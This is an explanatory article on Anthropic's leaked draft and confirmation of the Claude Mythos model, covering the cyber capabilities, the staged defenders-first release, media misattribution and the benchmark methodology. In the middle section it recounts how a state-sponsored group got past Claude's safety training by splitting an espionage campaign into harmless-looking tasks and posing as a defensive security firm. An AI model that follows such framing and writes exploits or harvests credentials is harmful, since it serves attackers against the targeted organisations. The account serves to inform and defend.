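# Anthropic's March 2026 confirmation of Claude Mythos and its cautious early-access rollout

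## Anthropic's models in March 2026 and the leak that led to the confirmation

Claude Mythos is a series of AI models made by Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude chatbot. The public learned of it on 26 March 2026, when the business magazine Fortune reported on a draft announcement that Anthropic had left in an open data store. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was testing a new model with a few customers, which it called "a step change". The model's name and a plan to release it slowly came from the draft. The release would start with people who defend computer systems, because the model was so good at attacking them.

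### The Claude range

The Claude models are large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and, with the right tools, carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. In March 2026 Anthropic sold them in three sizes. Haiku was the smallest, fastest and cheapest, Sonnet was in the middle, and Opus was the largest and most capable. The best model on sale was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released on 5 February. It cost $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million tokens of output. A token is a word or part of a word. Sonnet 4.6, also released in February, cost $3 and $15, but Anthropic still recommended Opus 4.6 for the hardest work, such as restructuring a large body of code.

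Opus 4.6 was a demanding baseline. At its launch it had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of programming by AI agents, and led the other frontier models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Its release also shows what was normal for Anthropic at the time. Selected partners tried the model first, and on the day of the announcement anyone could use it. Early access before a launch was therefore nothing new. (The three sizes no longer cover the range: Anthropic's *Models overview* now lists Claude Fable 5.2, a descendant of the leaked model, above Opus, Sonnet and Haiku.)

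### Vulnerabilities, exploits and zero-days

On the day Opus 4.6 came out, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues on Anthropic's security team published an example from their work using the model to look for flaws in open-source software. The example was CGIF, a library (ready-made code that other programs use) for processing GIF images. GIF files use a compression method called LZW, which keeps a table of patterns that have already appeared and replaces each repeat with a short code. Compression almost always makes data smaller, and CGIF's programmers had assumed that it always does. However, the table has a fixed size, and when it fills up, LZW inserts an extra marker to clear it. Data deliberately built to fill the table can come out larger than it went in, which makes CGIF write past the end of the memory it has set aside.

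The mistaken assumption is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is the code or sequence of inputs that uses the flaw to cause a crash or break-in. The simplest exploit here is image data that causes the spill, and Claude produced such data to prove that the flaw was real. A skilled attacker would try to make the spilled data overwrite something important, until the victim's computer ran the attacker's own instructions. The flaw was also a zero-day until CGIF's maintainers learned of it, because they had had no days to fix it. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a zero-day attack as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability. The maintainers have since patched the flaw.

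Programmers have looked for such flaws for years with fuzzers, which feed a program huge amounts of random input to see what breaks. Random input seldom produces the exact sequence of operations that triggers the CGIF flaw, and a test could run every line of the library and still miss it. Opus 4.6 found it by working out what LZW does. Carlini and colleagues had given the model a simulated computer and ordinary tools, with no special instructions for using them. They limited the search to memory errors, which are fairly easy to confirm because they tend to crash the program. People checked the findings before reporting them, and by 5 February the team had confirmed more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities.

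Opus 4.6 was much worse at exploiting security flaws than at finding them. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. The researchers then gave the model the bugs they had reported and asked for working attacks, counting a success only if the attack could read and write a file on the target machine. They ran the test several hundred times, at a cost of about $4,000, and Opus 4.6 succeeded with two of the bugs. Both exploits worked only in a test environment from which the researchers had removed some of a modern browser's defences, including the sandbox, which limits what a compromised web page can do to the rest of the computer.

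On 6 March, twenty days before the leak, Ben Asher and colleagues published their conclusion that defenders had the advantage for now. They thought the gap between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them was unlikely to last "very long", and wrote that Anthropic would have to consider further safeguards once a model closed it.

### Why AI companies were already worried

Skill at finding vulnerabilities is dual-use, meaning that it helps both attackers and defenders. A model can find the flaw in CGIF for someone who wants to repair the library or for someone who wants to break into a computer that runs it. Much depends on whether attackers or defenders find a flaw first, as the Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan observed in *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities* (2026). Defenders also need more time, because a repair protects nobody until users install it. In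 February, about seven weeks before the leak, Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told the news site Axios that the company wanted defenders to have such tools first. The leaked release plan was based on the same principle.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real case of misuse, which the company detected in mid-September 2025. The hackers, whom Anthropic judged "with high confidence" to be a Chinese state-sponsored group, used its programming tool, Claude Code, against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. To get round the model's safety training, they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm doing defensive testing. Claude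 then surveyed the targets' systems, wrote exploit code, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

Some retellings overstate the case, and outsiders had to take much of the story on trust. Techzine, covering the Mythos leak, wrote that the group had used Claude Code to infiltrate roughly 30 organisations, but Anthropic claimed only that the group tried about thirty and got into "a small number". Claude sometimes invented passwords, or presented public information as a secret it had extracted. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Anthropic and outside experts both said effective attacks of this kind still need skilled people. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are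 running cyber espionage attacks* includes the complaint that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other organisations check whether the same hackers had been in their systems.

OpenAI had reached a similar point with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on the same day as Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous abilities. A "High" model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, either by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating both the discovery and the exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

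OpenAI gave the rating as a precaution. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the published report on the model's abilities and risks, said the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model was so capable. But the model was the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests: hacking puzzles at professional level, known flaws in real web applications, and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI considered this result necessary but not sufficient for the rating, and gave the rating because it could no longer rule the ability out. Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, an outside test, gave some support to OpenAI's doubt. It found GPT-5.3-Codex strong on narrow, well-defined tasks, but the model completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, where it had to plan over many steps and adapt. In March OpenAI applied the same kind of safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking,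 its first general-purpose model to have them.

In February, OpenAI let paying ChatGPT users have GPT-5.3-Codex for everyday programming, but it delayed full access through its API (the channel through which other companies' software uses a model) and limited more sensitive uses to vetted security professionals. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 to everyone the same month and relied on monitoring. It built six new "probes", which measure activity inside the model as it writes an answer and flag signs of hacking, and it kept the option of blocking malicious traffic. Nolan called OpenAI's approach more cautious. The slow release described in the leaked draft was therefore a change of course for Anthropic, and OpenAI had already done something similar.

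### The open data store

Anthropic publishes its blog through an off-the-shelf content management system from an outside supplier, which stores text and images and supplies them to its website. Any file that staff uploaded was public unless somebody changed a setting to make it private, and the system typically gave each file its own web address. Ordinary visitors to the website saw only the finished pages, but anyone with some technical knowledge could query the store directly and get back unpublished files as well, without a login or an exploit. Nolan's *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (2026) describes this mechanism, drawing on security professionals who had analysed the files. The vulnerability was a default setting that somebody had forgotten to change. NIST counts weak procedures and controls as vulnerabilities, as well as faulty code.

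One of the unpublished files was a launch post for a new model. *How the Claude Mythos leak happened*, a developer's later reconstruction on iter.ca, dates the post to mid-March. If that is right, outsiders may have been able to read it for nearly two weeks, and Anthropic's staff were drafting it within days of the Firefox team's warning about the next generation of models.

It remains unclear who found the store first. According to Quartz, Nolan identified the exposed data, and two security researchers then assessed it at Fortune's request. Techzine credited the researchers with the discovery. Fortune's own article, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026), is the best evidence, and it fully supports neither version. In it, Nolan wrote that Roy Paz, a senior AI security researcher at LayerX Security, and Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity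 researcher at the University of Cambridge, had "separately located and reviewed" the documents. Nolan added that Fortune had asked Pauwels to assess the material, but did not say the same of Paz.

Most coverage repeated Pauwels's figure of close to 3,000 publicly accessible assets that Anthropic had never published on its news or research pages. An asset can be any stored file, and many of these were discarded images, banners and logos from old blog posts. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) therefore overstated the matter by calling them nearly 3,000 "internal documents". Besides the launch post, the store held a few private items, including a PDF about an invitation-only retreat for European chief executives at an English country manor, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was due to attend.

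On Thursday 26 March Fortune told Anthropic about the open data store, and the company blocked the public from searching it and retrieving files. Anthropic blamed human error in configuring the system and said that its AI tools had played no part. The developer behind iter.ca found that the system still gave out earlier versions of documents, including the deleted launch post, and wrote to Anthropic that night. By the next morning the company had made a login necessary for all access. On 27 March The Decoder reported that what appeared to be the leaked post had surfaced online in two versions, almost identical except that one named the model Mythos and the other Capybara.

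Fortune published two reports by Nolan on the Thursday evening, one about the security lapse at 10:25 Eastern time and one about the model at 10:27. The draft alone would have been weak evidence for a story about a model. It was structured data for a web page, with headings and a publication date, which suggested a planned launch, but companies also draft announcements that they later rewrite or abandon. Before publishing, Fortune asked Anthropic about the draft.

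## What Anthropic told Fortune, and what came only from the leaked draft

Anthropic replied to Fortune with four sentences about the model and a few more about the leak. Nolan's two reports of 26 March combine these on-the-record replies from a spokesperson with extracts from the unpublished draft launch post and Nolan's own summaries of it. Anthropic vouched only for the spokesperson's replies. Much of what made the story famous, including the model's name and the warning about hacking, came from the extracts and summaries.

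The table takes the claims one at a time. Quotation marks show exact words. Where there are none, the wording is Nolan's.

| Claim | Source | Key words |
|---|---|---|
| A new model exists | Spokesperson | "We're developing a general purpose model" |
| Where it is better | Spokesperson | "meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity" |
| How big the advance is | Spokesperson | "a step change" |
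| Its rank among Anthropic's models | Spokesperson | "the most capable we've built to date" |
| Who is using it | Spokesperson | "a small group of early access customers" |
| Whether early access is unusual | Spokesperson | "standard practice across the industry" |
| How Anthropic will release it | Spokesperson | "being deliberate about how we release it" |
| What the leaked files were | Spokesperson | "early drafts of content considered for publication" |
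| Why they leaked | Spokesperson | "human error in the CMS configuration" |
| Whether AI tools caused the leak | Spokesperson | "unrelated to Claude, Cowork, or any Anthropic AI tools" |
| What the leak did not involve | Spokesperson | "core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data, or security architecture" |
| The model's name | Draft | "Claude Capybara"; Claude Mythos |
| Its place in the range | Draft | "larger and more intelligent than our Opus models" |
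| Its rank among Anthropic's models | Draft | "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed" |
| Comparison with Opus 4.6 | Draft | "dramatically higher scores" |
| Its lead in hacking | Draft | "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" |
| What will follow it | Draft | "an upcoming wave of models" |
| Attitude to the release | Draft | "act with extra caution" |
| Purpose of early access | Draft | "giving them a head start" |
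| State of training | Fortune's paraphrase of the draft | the company had completed training Claude Mythos |
| Cost and readiness | Fortune's paraphrase of the draft | expensive to run and not yet ready for general release |
| Degree of danger | Fortune's paraphrase of the draft | unprecedented cybersecurity risks |
| What Anthropic fears | Fortune's interpretation | hackers could use the model to run large-scale cyberattacks |

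### The spokesperson's statement

*Anthropic data leak reveals powerful, secret Mythos AI model* (Oreskovic, 2026), published in Fortune's technology newsletter the next morning, reprinted all four of the spokesperson's sentences about the model. They include no name, test result, price or release date. Nolan had asked about the draft, so the reply was plainly about the model it described, and the spokesperson did not dispute the name. But no quoted reply from Anthropic includes the word "Mythos".

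In the statement, the spokesperson mentioned cybersecurity once, in a list of things the model does well, and did not call the model dangerous. The spokesperson attributed the "deliberate" release to "the strength of its capabilities", which could refer to any of its abilities. The word "deliberate" also committed Anthropic to very little, since the company could have honoured it by delaying the launch for a month, adding safeguards or limiting the number of customers.

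The spokesperson also described early access as routine, which was accurate, as the launch of Opus 4.6 had shown. The only on-the-record evidence that Anthropic planned an unusually cautious rollout was therefore one adjective, and the rest of the evidence was in the leaked draft.

The spokesperson did not say what the "step change", meaning a sudden jump rather than a gradual improvement, was in. Nolan added "in AI performance" in the report on the model and "in AI capabilities" in the report on the leak. The spokesperson's next words, "the most capable we've built to date", compare the model only with Anthropic's own. The spokesperson did not rank it against models from OpenAI or Google, though either of Nolan's phrases could suggest an advance for the whole field.

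The comments on the leak had the narrower purpose of reassuring customers. The spokesperson said that the files "did not involve" Anthropic's AI systems, presumably meaning the systems themselves rather than information about them, because one of the files described a new system at length.

### The bolder language of the draft

The draft made stronger claims than the spokesperson on every point they both covered. Where the spokesperson described "meaningful advances", the draft claimed "dramatically higher scores" than Opus 4.6 in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. It called the model "by far the most powerful", while the spokesperson called it "the most capable". The draft also compared the model with everyone else's, which the spokesperson avoided, and said it was far ahead in cyber capabilities.

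Anthropic's staff wrote the leaked draft as a launch post to present a product to customers, and superlatives are normal in that kind of writing, so the draft doesn't deserve more trust just because outsiders weren't yet supposed to see it. The two texts alone don't show whether the spokesperson used milder wording because the company doubted the stronger claims or only because press officers are careful about products they cannot yet sell.

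The spokesperson's statement and the leaked draft do not conflict over training. The spokesperson said "developing", while the draft's subtitle, which The Decoder quoted after the text surfaced online, said that Anthropic had "finished training" the model. A company still has work to do at that point. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to launch new ‘Claude Mythos’ model with advanced reasoning features* (2026) explains, in a passage about OpenAI's next model, that pretraining usually builds the core capabilities and smaller adjustments for efficiency, safety and usability come afterwards. "Developing" can reasonably describe those adjustments and testing with customers.

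Anthropic wrote in the draft that the model was "very expensive for us to serve" and would be very expensive for customers too, according to the passages in The Decoder. The company was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release". Some critics later saw cost as a motive for restricting the model. The spokesperson did not mention cost in the quoted replies.

Most readers saw the draft's best-known sentence in two pieces. Nolan quoted the claim that the model was far ahead in cyber capabilities and, separately, the warning about a coming wave of models whose attacks would "far outpace the efforts of defenders". Gold and Lyngaas printed the whole sentence, which begins with "Although", in a CNN report the following week, *Anthropic’s next model could be a ‘watershed moment’ for cybersecurity*. The full sentence concedes that Mythos was ahead for the moment but puts more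 weight on the threat from later models, whoever developed them.

Nolan summarized the sentence as saying that Anthropic feared hackers would use "the model" for large-scale attacks. The sentence about the wave doesn't go that far, but another part of the draft supports his summary. There, the draft said Anthropic wanted to understand "the model's potential near-term risks in the realm of cybersecurity", and to learn about them from more than its own testing. The draft therefore raised concerns about both this model and its successors and rivals.

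### Mythos and Capybara

Fortune reported that the names Claude Mythos and Capybara "appear to refer to the same underlying model". The two versions of the post that surfaced on 27 March suggest that they do. According to The Decoder, the Capybara version changed the name in the title and body but left Claude Mythos in the subtitle. Fortune probably worked at least partly from that version, because its extracts use the name "Claude Capybara" while its summary says that Anthropic had finished training Claude Mythos.

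The draft also called Capybara "a new name for a new tier of model" above Opus. The word could therefore mean either a particular model or the class it belonged to, which misled some reporters. *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns* (Curry, 2026), on the technology site eWeek, described Mythos and Capybara as two separate forthcoming releases, with Mythos possibly replacing Opus and Capybara larger still. SiliconANGLE wrote of "the Capybara edition of Mythos".

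In both versions of the post, Anthropic explains that it chose the name to evoke "the deep connective tissue that links together knowledge and ideas". This makes some sense for Mythos but very little for Capybara, the name of a rodent, which is further evidence that Mythos came first and Capybara was a late substitute.

Anthropic went back to the name Mythos when it announced the model on 7 April. *Project Glasswing* (2026) calls it Claude Mythos Preview and gives a new explanation of the name in a footnote: it comes from the Ancient Greek for "utterance" or "narrative", the stories through which civilisations made sense of the world. The announcement also refers to "Mythos-class models" and does not mention Capybara. The name the public learned from the leak was therefore correct, but on 26 March it was one of two candidates, and Anthropic had confirmed neither.

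### The plan to put defenders first

The draft described a staged release. A small group of organisations would get the model first, to give them "a head start" in strengthening their code before AI-driven attacks became common. The Decoder adds that these customers were to evaluate the model's uses in cybersecurity and that API access would then widen gradually. General release would come last, after the work on efficiency. Anthropic also planned to publish what it learned about the risks so that defenders could prepare. Neither Fortune nor The Decoder reported a timetable for the later stages, or a test that the model or its safeguards would have to pass before the next group got access.

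Nolan wrote that the plan would "focus on cyber defenders", but the sentence quoted from the draft refers to "organizations" and their codebases. That would include any company that writes software, such as a bank or a browser maker, as well as security firms. As the story spread, reports described the group more narrowly. Quartz wrote of "cyber defense organizations", and PYMNTS's *Concerns About AI Model Capabilities Drive Down Cybersecurity Stocks*, citing Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic planned to share test results with "cyber firms".

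None of this was in the spokesperson's quoted replies. In the draft, Anthropic wrote that it intended to give defenders access first because the model, and others like it, would make attacks easier. On 26 March it said publicly that it was being deliberate and that a few customers were testing a strong model. The two accounts are compatible, but they give different purposes for early access. Customers had the model "to test the model" according to the statement, and to repair their own software according to the draft. They could have been doing both, but nothing Anthropic said that day established that they were.

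If Anthropic had opened the model to every paying customer in April, outsiders could have complained that it had abandoned its draft plan, but it would not have broken a promise. The company first stated the plan and its security reason publicly on 7 April, in wording close to the draft's. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, a page about the programme through which it carried out the plan, says that the company is giving partners' defenders "a head start with our newest frontier model".

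In the twelve days between, one other source gave evidence of the security reason. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 29 March that Anthropic was privately warning senior government officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. If so, the company was giving officials a far more alarming account than its spokesperson gave Fortune. The report named no official and quoted no document for the warnings, so it is weaker evidence than an on-the-record statement, but it suggests that the worry in the draft was more than marketing language.

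### What "early drafts" concedes

Anthropic described the exposed files as "early drafts of content considered for publication". In doing so, it conceded that the files were genuine, that its own people had produced them, and that it had at least thought about publishing them.

The spokesperson neither confirmed nor withdrew the draft's claims about the new tier, the lead over rivals or the order of release. An "early" draft could be factually wrong, out of date, or the work of one person whose colleagues disagreed.

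The word "considered" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that Anthropic was still weighing the post in late March or that it had already dropped it. The Decoder slightly misquoted the phrase as drafts "that were being considered for publication", which removes the ambiguity by suggesting that Anthropic was still deciding. From this The Decoder inferred that Anthropic was choosing between two names. It may well be right, but the two versions are better evidence for that than the misquoted sentence.

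It is also unclear what the phrase covered. It appears in Nolan's report on the security lapse, where the spokesperson was describing the exposed material in general, and Nolan thought the company was trying to play down the significance of some of it. The description was loose, since one of the files was an image whose title referred to an employee's "parental leave", which Anthropic is unlikely to have considered for publication. The spokesperson was summarising a large, mixed collection of files in one line, so "early" may not accurately describe the launch post.

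The post looks fairly advanced, since it already had a publication date and somebody had gone through it to change the name. But "early" seems accurate for the form of the launch. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company had been testing the model internally and with a smaller group. Anthropic's Logan Graham said the feedback was "overwhelmingly clear" and "We then decided to launch it this way." By that account, Anthropic decided on the restricted launch of 7 April after the trials, so whoever wrote the draft could not have known exactly how it would turn out.

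Graham also told Axios that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version of the model generally available. The draft leaves room for that, since it promised more efficiency only "before any general release". But the gradual widening of API access that The Decoder found in the same text suggests that the model was expected to reach ordinary customers eventually.

### How later coverage mixed the voices

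Fortune generally labelled its sources well, but many outlets that retold the story did not, and they made several kinds of errors.

The most common error was to attribute the draft's words to Anthropic. Quartz opened by saying that Anthropic was testing a model called Claude Mythos, "the company confirmed", and later wrote that Anthropic "said" early access would focus on cyber defence. The company had confirmed a model without naming it, and had said nothing on the record about defence. SiliconANGLE cited Anthropic's statement to Fortune as the source for the news that engineers had finished training Claude Mythos. Euronews (2026) wrote on 30 March that Anthropic "said" it was making the model more efficient before any general release, a claim that also came from the draft. One online encyclopaedia's article on the model still says that Anthropic acknowledged Mythos to Fortune and said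 that it presented significant risks to cybersecurity, although the spokesperson's quoted replies contain neither the name nor the risks.

Gold and Lyngaas reported the draft's plan as if it were already happening, writing that Anthropic "is letting certain organizations test the model ahead of time to improve their systems". The draft is in the present tense because it was written to be read on launch day. Anthropic had not replied to CNN's request for comment, so the reporters had no independent confirmation that early-access customers were already using the model for defence. They may still have been right, since Anthropic wrote in April that many of its partners had already been using Mythos Preview "for several weeks".

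The attribution of the phrase "unprecedented cybersecurity risks" changed the most. In less than a month, a reporter's summary came to be presented as a direct quotation from Anthropic. Nolan first used the phrase to paraphrase the draft, without quotation marks, in an article that quotes the draft freely elsewhere. By the next day PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg's account of Fortune's report, was quoting "poses unprecedented cybersecurity risks" as something the draft stated. On 8 April Euronews (2026) presented the same words as what Anthropic "said at the time" of the leak. Two weeks later, in a report on unauthorised access to the model, Euronews wrote that the company "says" Mythos is too powerful to release because it poses these risks, again putting the phrase in quotation marks. Even Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* that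 the company "has been concerned" about unprecedented risks, although the article is careful elsewhere to attribute the draft's claims to the draft.

The phrase may still be accurate. In April, Anthropic itself said the consequences for economies and national security "could be severe", which is about as strong. But the outlets that carried "unprecedented" were repeating the same paraphrase, so they don't count as separate confirmations.

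Some writers made the opposite mistake and attributed the spokesperson's words to the leak. Curry attributed "meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity" to the leaked document. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, a newsletter published on the day of the April announcement, said Anthropic had accidentally leaked the existence of a model that represented "a step change". The company had deliberately used that phrase with a reporter after the leak. Such mistakes obscure Anthropic's choice to make a strong claim when it could have declined to comment. Platformer also called the model "Claude Mythos Preview" in its account of the leak, although no reporter is known to have found that name in the March documents.

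The investment bank Berenberg was too cautious. In a note that Sharecast News (2026) reported on 27 March, the bank said there was "no official confirmation from Anthropic". Anthropic had confirmed the model the previous evening, though not the hacking claims that were Berenberg's main subject. Sharecast's summary of the note also describes "incremental advances" in reasoning, coding and cybersecurity. The spokesperson had listed the same three areas but called the advances "meaningful", and "incremental" is nearly the opposite of "step change".

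Anthropic's spokesperson called Mythos "general purpose" from the start, which is a better description than the one Euronews gave on 22 April, "designed for enterprise security". Euronews may have described it that way because security firms were among its first users. On its Project Glasswing page, Anthropic says the model's skill in cybersecurity is "a direct result" of broader ability, because a model that can understand and change complicated software can also find the flaws in it.

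### What the statements are worth as evidence

The statement is good evidence that the model existed and that customers were using it. Anthropic was in a position to know, it was answering a specific question, and early-access customers could have contradicted a false reply. The announcement twelve days later confirmed both.

The draft is good evidence of what Anthropic intended, and in one respect better evidence than the statement. Anthropic's staff had written down the defenders-first plan and the reason for it before any reporter asked about the model, so the company cannot have invented the plan afterwards to make an embarrassing leak look responsible. But the draft doesn't show that senior managers had approved the plan. The written reason might also have been only one of several, and a launch post is unlikely to include the less flattering ones.

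Neither text gives much indication of how large the advance was, because Anthropic has used similar language for models of very different importance. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* product page describes Opus 4.6 as "our most capable model to date" and the later Opus 5 as "a step-change improvement for the Opus tier". In June 2024 Anthropic had already credited Claude 3.5 Sonnet with "step-change improvements" in interpreting images. A company that keeps improving its models can truthfully call nearly every new flagship its most capable, however small the improvement.

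The claim of "dramatically higher scores" is more useful because it includes a baseline, Opus 4.6, and three fields for comparing the two models. Fortune and The Decoder reported no scores from the draft. Anthropic published its first figures on 7 April.

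## Anthropic's own measurements of the "step change"

Most of the figures that Anthropic published on 7 April are in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. In the abstract, the company claims "a striking leap in scores" over Opus 4.6. In numbers, a step change could mean that the model's general ability jumped above the level that earlier progress predicted, or that the model did something earlier models almost never managed.

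Anthropic's tests found a far larger improvement in exploit writing than in general ability. Mythos Preview often produced a working exploit, which Opus 4.6 almost never did. The gain in general ability equaled about five months of normal progress, with a wide margin of error.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

Scores on single tests are a poor measure of a jump in capability, because a gain from 90 to 95 per cent on an easy test may mean less than a gain from 20 to 40 per cent on a hard one. Anthropic therefore combined scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. It adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI and called its version the Anthropic ECI (AECI). The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's internal ones.

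The method is item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who have sat different papers. It gives every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty, on the same scale. In its usual form the formula is:

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

Here e is about 2.718, and s is a number for each benchmark that sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and values of s that best fit all the real scores. A model doesn't have to take every test, because a few scores are enough to estimate its ability, though with a wider margin of error.

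Suppose benchmark A has a difficulty of 140 and an s of 0.2. A model that scores 50 per cent on it has an ability of 140, and a model that scores 88 per cent has an ability of about 150. If the stronger model scores 50 per cent on a harder benchmark, B, then B has a difficulty of 150. A much better model that scores 98 per cent on A has an ability of about 159, and one more percentage point would raise that estimate to 163. In the middle of the range, a percentage point on A changes the estimate by only 0.2 points. A test that is too easy therefore gives very little information about the best models.

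Few of the benchmarks in Anthropic's collection were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview's score precisely. To estimate the uncertainty, the company recalculated the score 100 times, each time with a random 80 per cent of the benchmarks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, gives Mythos Preview a score of 158.91, with a 95 per cent range from 156.19 to 162.84. The width of that range equals five or six months of progress at Anthropic's earlier pace.

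### The slope ratio

To find out whether progress had sped up, Anthropic plotted AECI against time and fitted two straight lines, one up to a chosen model (the breakpoint) and one from there on. The slope ratio is the later line's slope divided by the earlier line's. The fits include only models that set a new company record.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company's best model scores 100, 110 and 120 in three successive Januaries, and that in July of the third year the company announces a model that scores 132. With the breakpoint at the 120-point model, the early slope is 10 points a year and the late slope is 12 points in half a year, or 24 a year, so the ratio is 2.4. With the breakpoint at the 110-point model, the late slope is 22 points in a year and a half, and the ratio falls to about 1.5. The ratio also depends on the announcement date. If the company had announced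 the same model in October, the ratio with the 120-point breakpoint would have been 1.6.

Anthropic tried three breakpoints, and its ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. An online summary of the method, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, copies out the slopes from the company's chart:

| Breakpoint | AECI points a year before | AECI points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
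| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Progress looks faster after every breakpoint, but the ratio of 4.28 is the least reliable. It depends on a single later model, which Anthropic announced only two months after Opus 4.6, so a delay of a few weeks would have changed the ratio a lot. *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026), an article on the forum LessWrong, takes its title from this ratio, since two months at 4.28 times the old speed equal about eight and a half months of progress. The article also estimates from the chart that scores rose by about 8 points, which would have taken roughly six months at the old pace.

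The distance above the old trend is a more robust measure. A comment under the LessWrong article quotes Anthropic's calculation from its system card for Opus 4.7. The old trend rises by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is about 5.8 points above it, or roughly five months ahead. This figure still depends on which benchmarks go into the index, which Anthropic named as its greatest uncertainty. Anthropic also reported that the size of the bend varied significantly when it changed the data or the method.

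With only one new model, nobody could tell a one-time step from a lasting increase in the speed of progress. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, was only about 1 point above the old trend line. In June, Mythos 5 was about as far above the line as Mythos Preview had been, and Anthropic concluded that the old trend had continued, "simply shifted up by the Mythos Preview capability jump".

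Anthropic attributed the gains to advances by its human researchers and interviewed them to confirm that AI had not helped much. It gave some external reviewers more information but otherwise kept the details secret, so most outsiders cannot assess the explanation. The model's size may be another cause. The LessWrong article cites the leaked description of a new tier larger than Opus and suggests that Anthropic used more computing power for training. Moving to a larger model would be consistent with a one-off jump, because a company can't do that with every release.

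### Reasoning and coding

The April card compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding and reasoning. All scores below are percentages.

| Test | Task | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real software problems | 93.9 | 80.8 | – | 80.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Fix harder problems across several files | 77.8 | 53.4 | 57.7 | 54.2 |
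| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete tasks by typing commands | 82 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 68.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 94.5 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 94.3 |
| USAMO 2026 | Write mathematical proofs | 97.6 | 42.3 | 95.2 | 74.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Answer very hard academic questions | 56.8 | 40.0 | 39.8 | 44.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer the same questions with web search and code | 64.7 | 53.1 | 52.1 | 51.4 |
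| GraphWalks | Trace links through a very long input | 80.0 | 38.7 | 21.4 | – |

The coding results most clearly support the draft's claim of "dramatically higher scores". On SWE-bench Pro, Mythos Preview failed fewer than half as many problems as Opus 4.6 and scored 20 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4.

SWE-bench takes its problems from public software projects, however, so a model may have seen the answers in training. Anthropic found some signs of this, including a Mythos Preview solution with exactly the same helper functions as the official one. To estimate the effect, the company had a Claude model compare every solution with the official answer and rate the probability of memorisation. It then removed the suspicious problems and recalculated the scores. At its reference setting, which removed 8 to 15 per cent of each test, the lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Mythos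 Preview had probably memorised some of the harder answers, but that cannot explain a 24-point gain.

The Terminal-Bench comparison with GPT-5.4 is inexact because OpenAI used its own specialised harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). The time limits also penalised models that think for longer. With a corrected version of the test and four hours per task, Mythos Preview rose to 92.1 per cent, while GPT-5.4 reached 75.3 per cent in OpenAI's Codex harness.

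Mythos Preview scored 97.6 per cent on the 2026 USAMO, the US mathematics olympiad for school students. This was more than double the score of Opus 4.6, but GPT-5.4 had already scored 95.2 per cent, so the step change for Anthropic mostly closed a gap with OpenAI. The contest took place after Anthropic had stopped collecting training data, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Three AI models marked the proofs, and the lowest mark counted. Two of them were Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself, which could have biased the result, but the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions.

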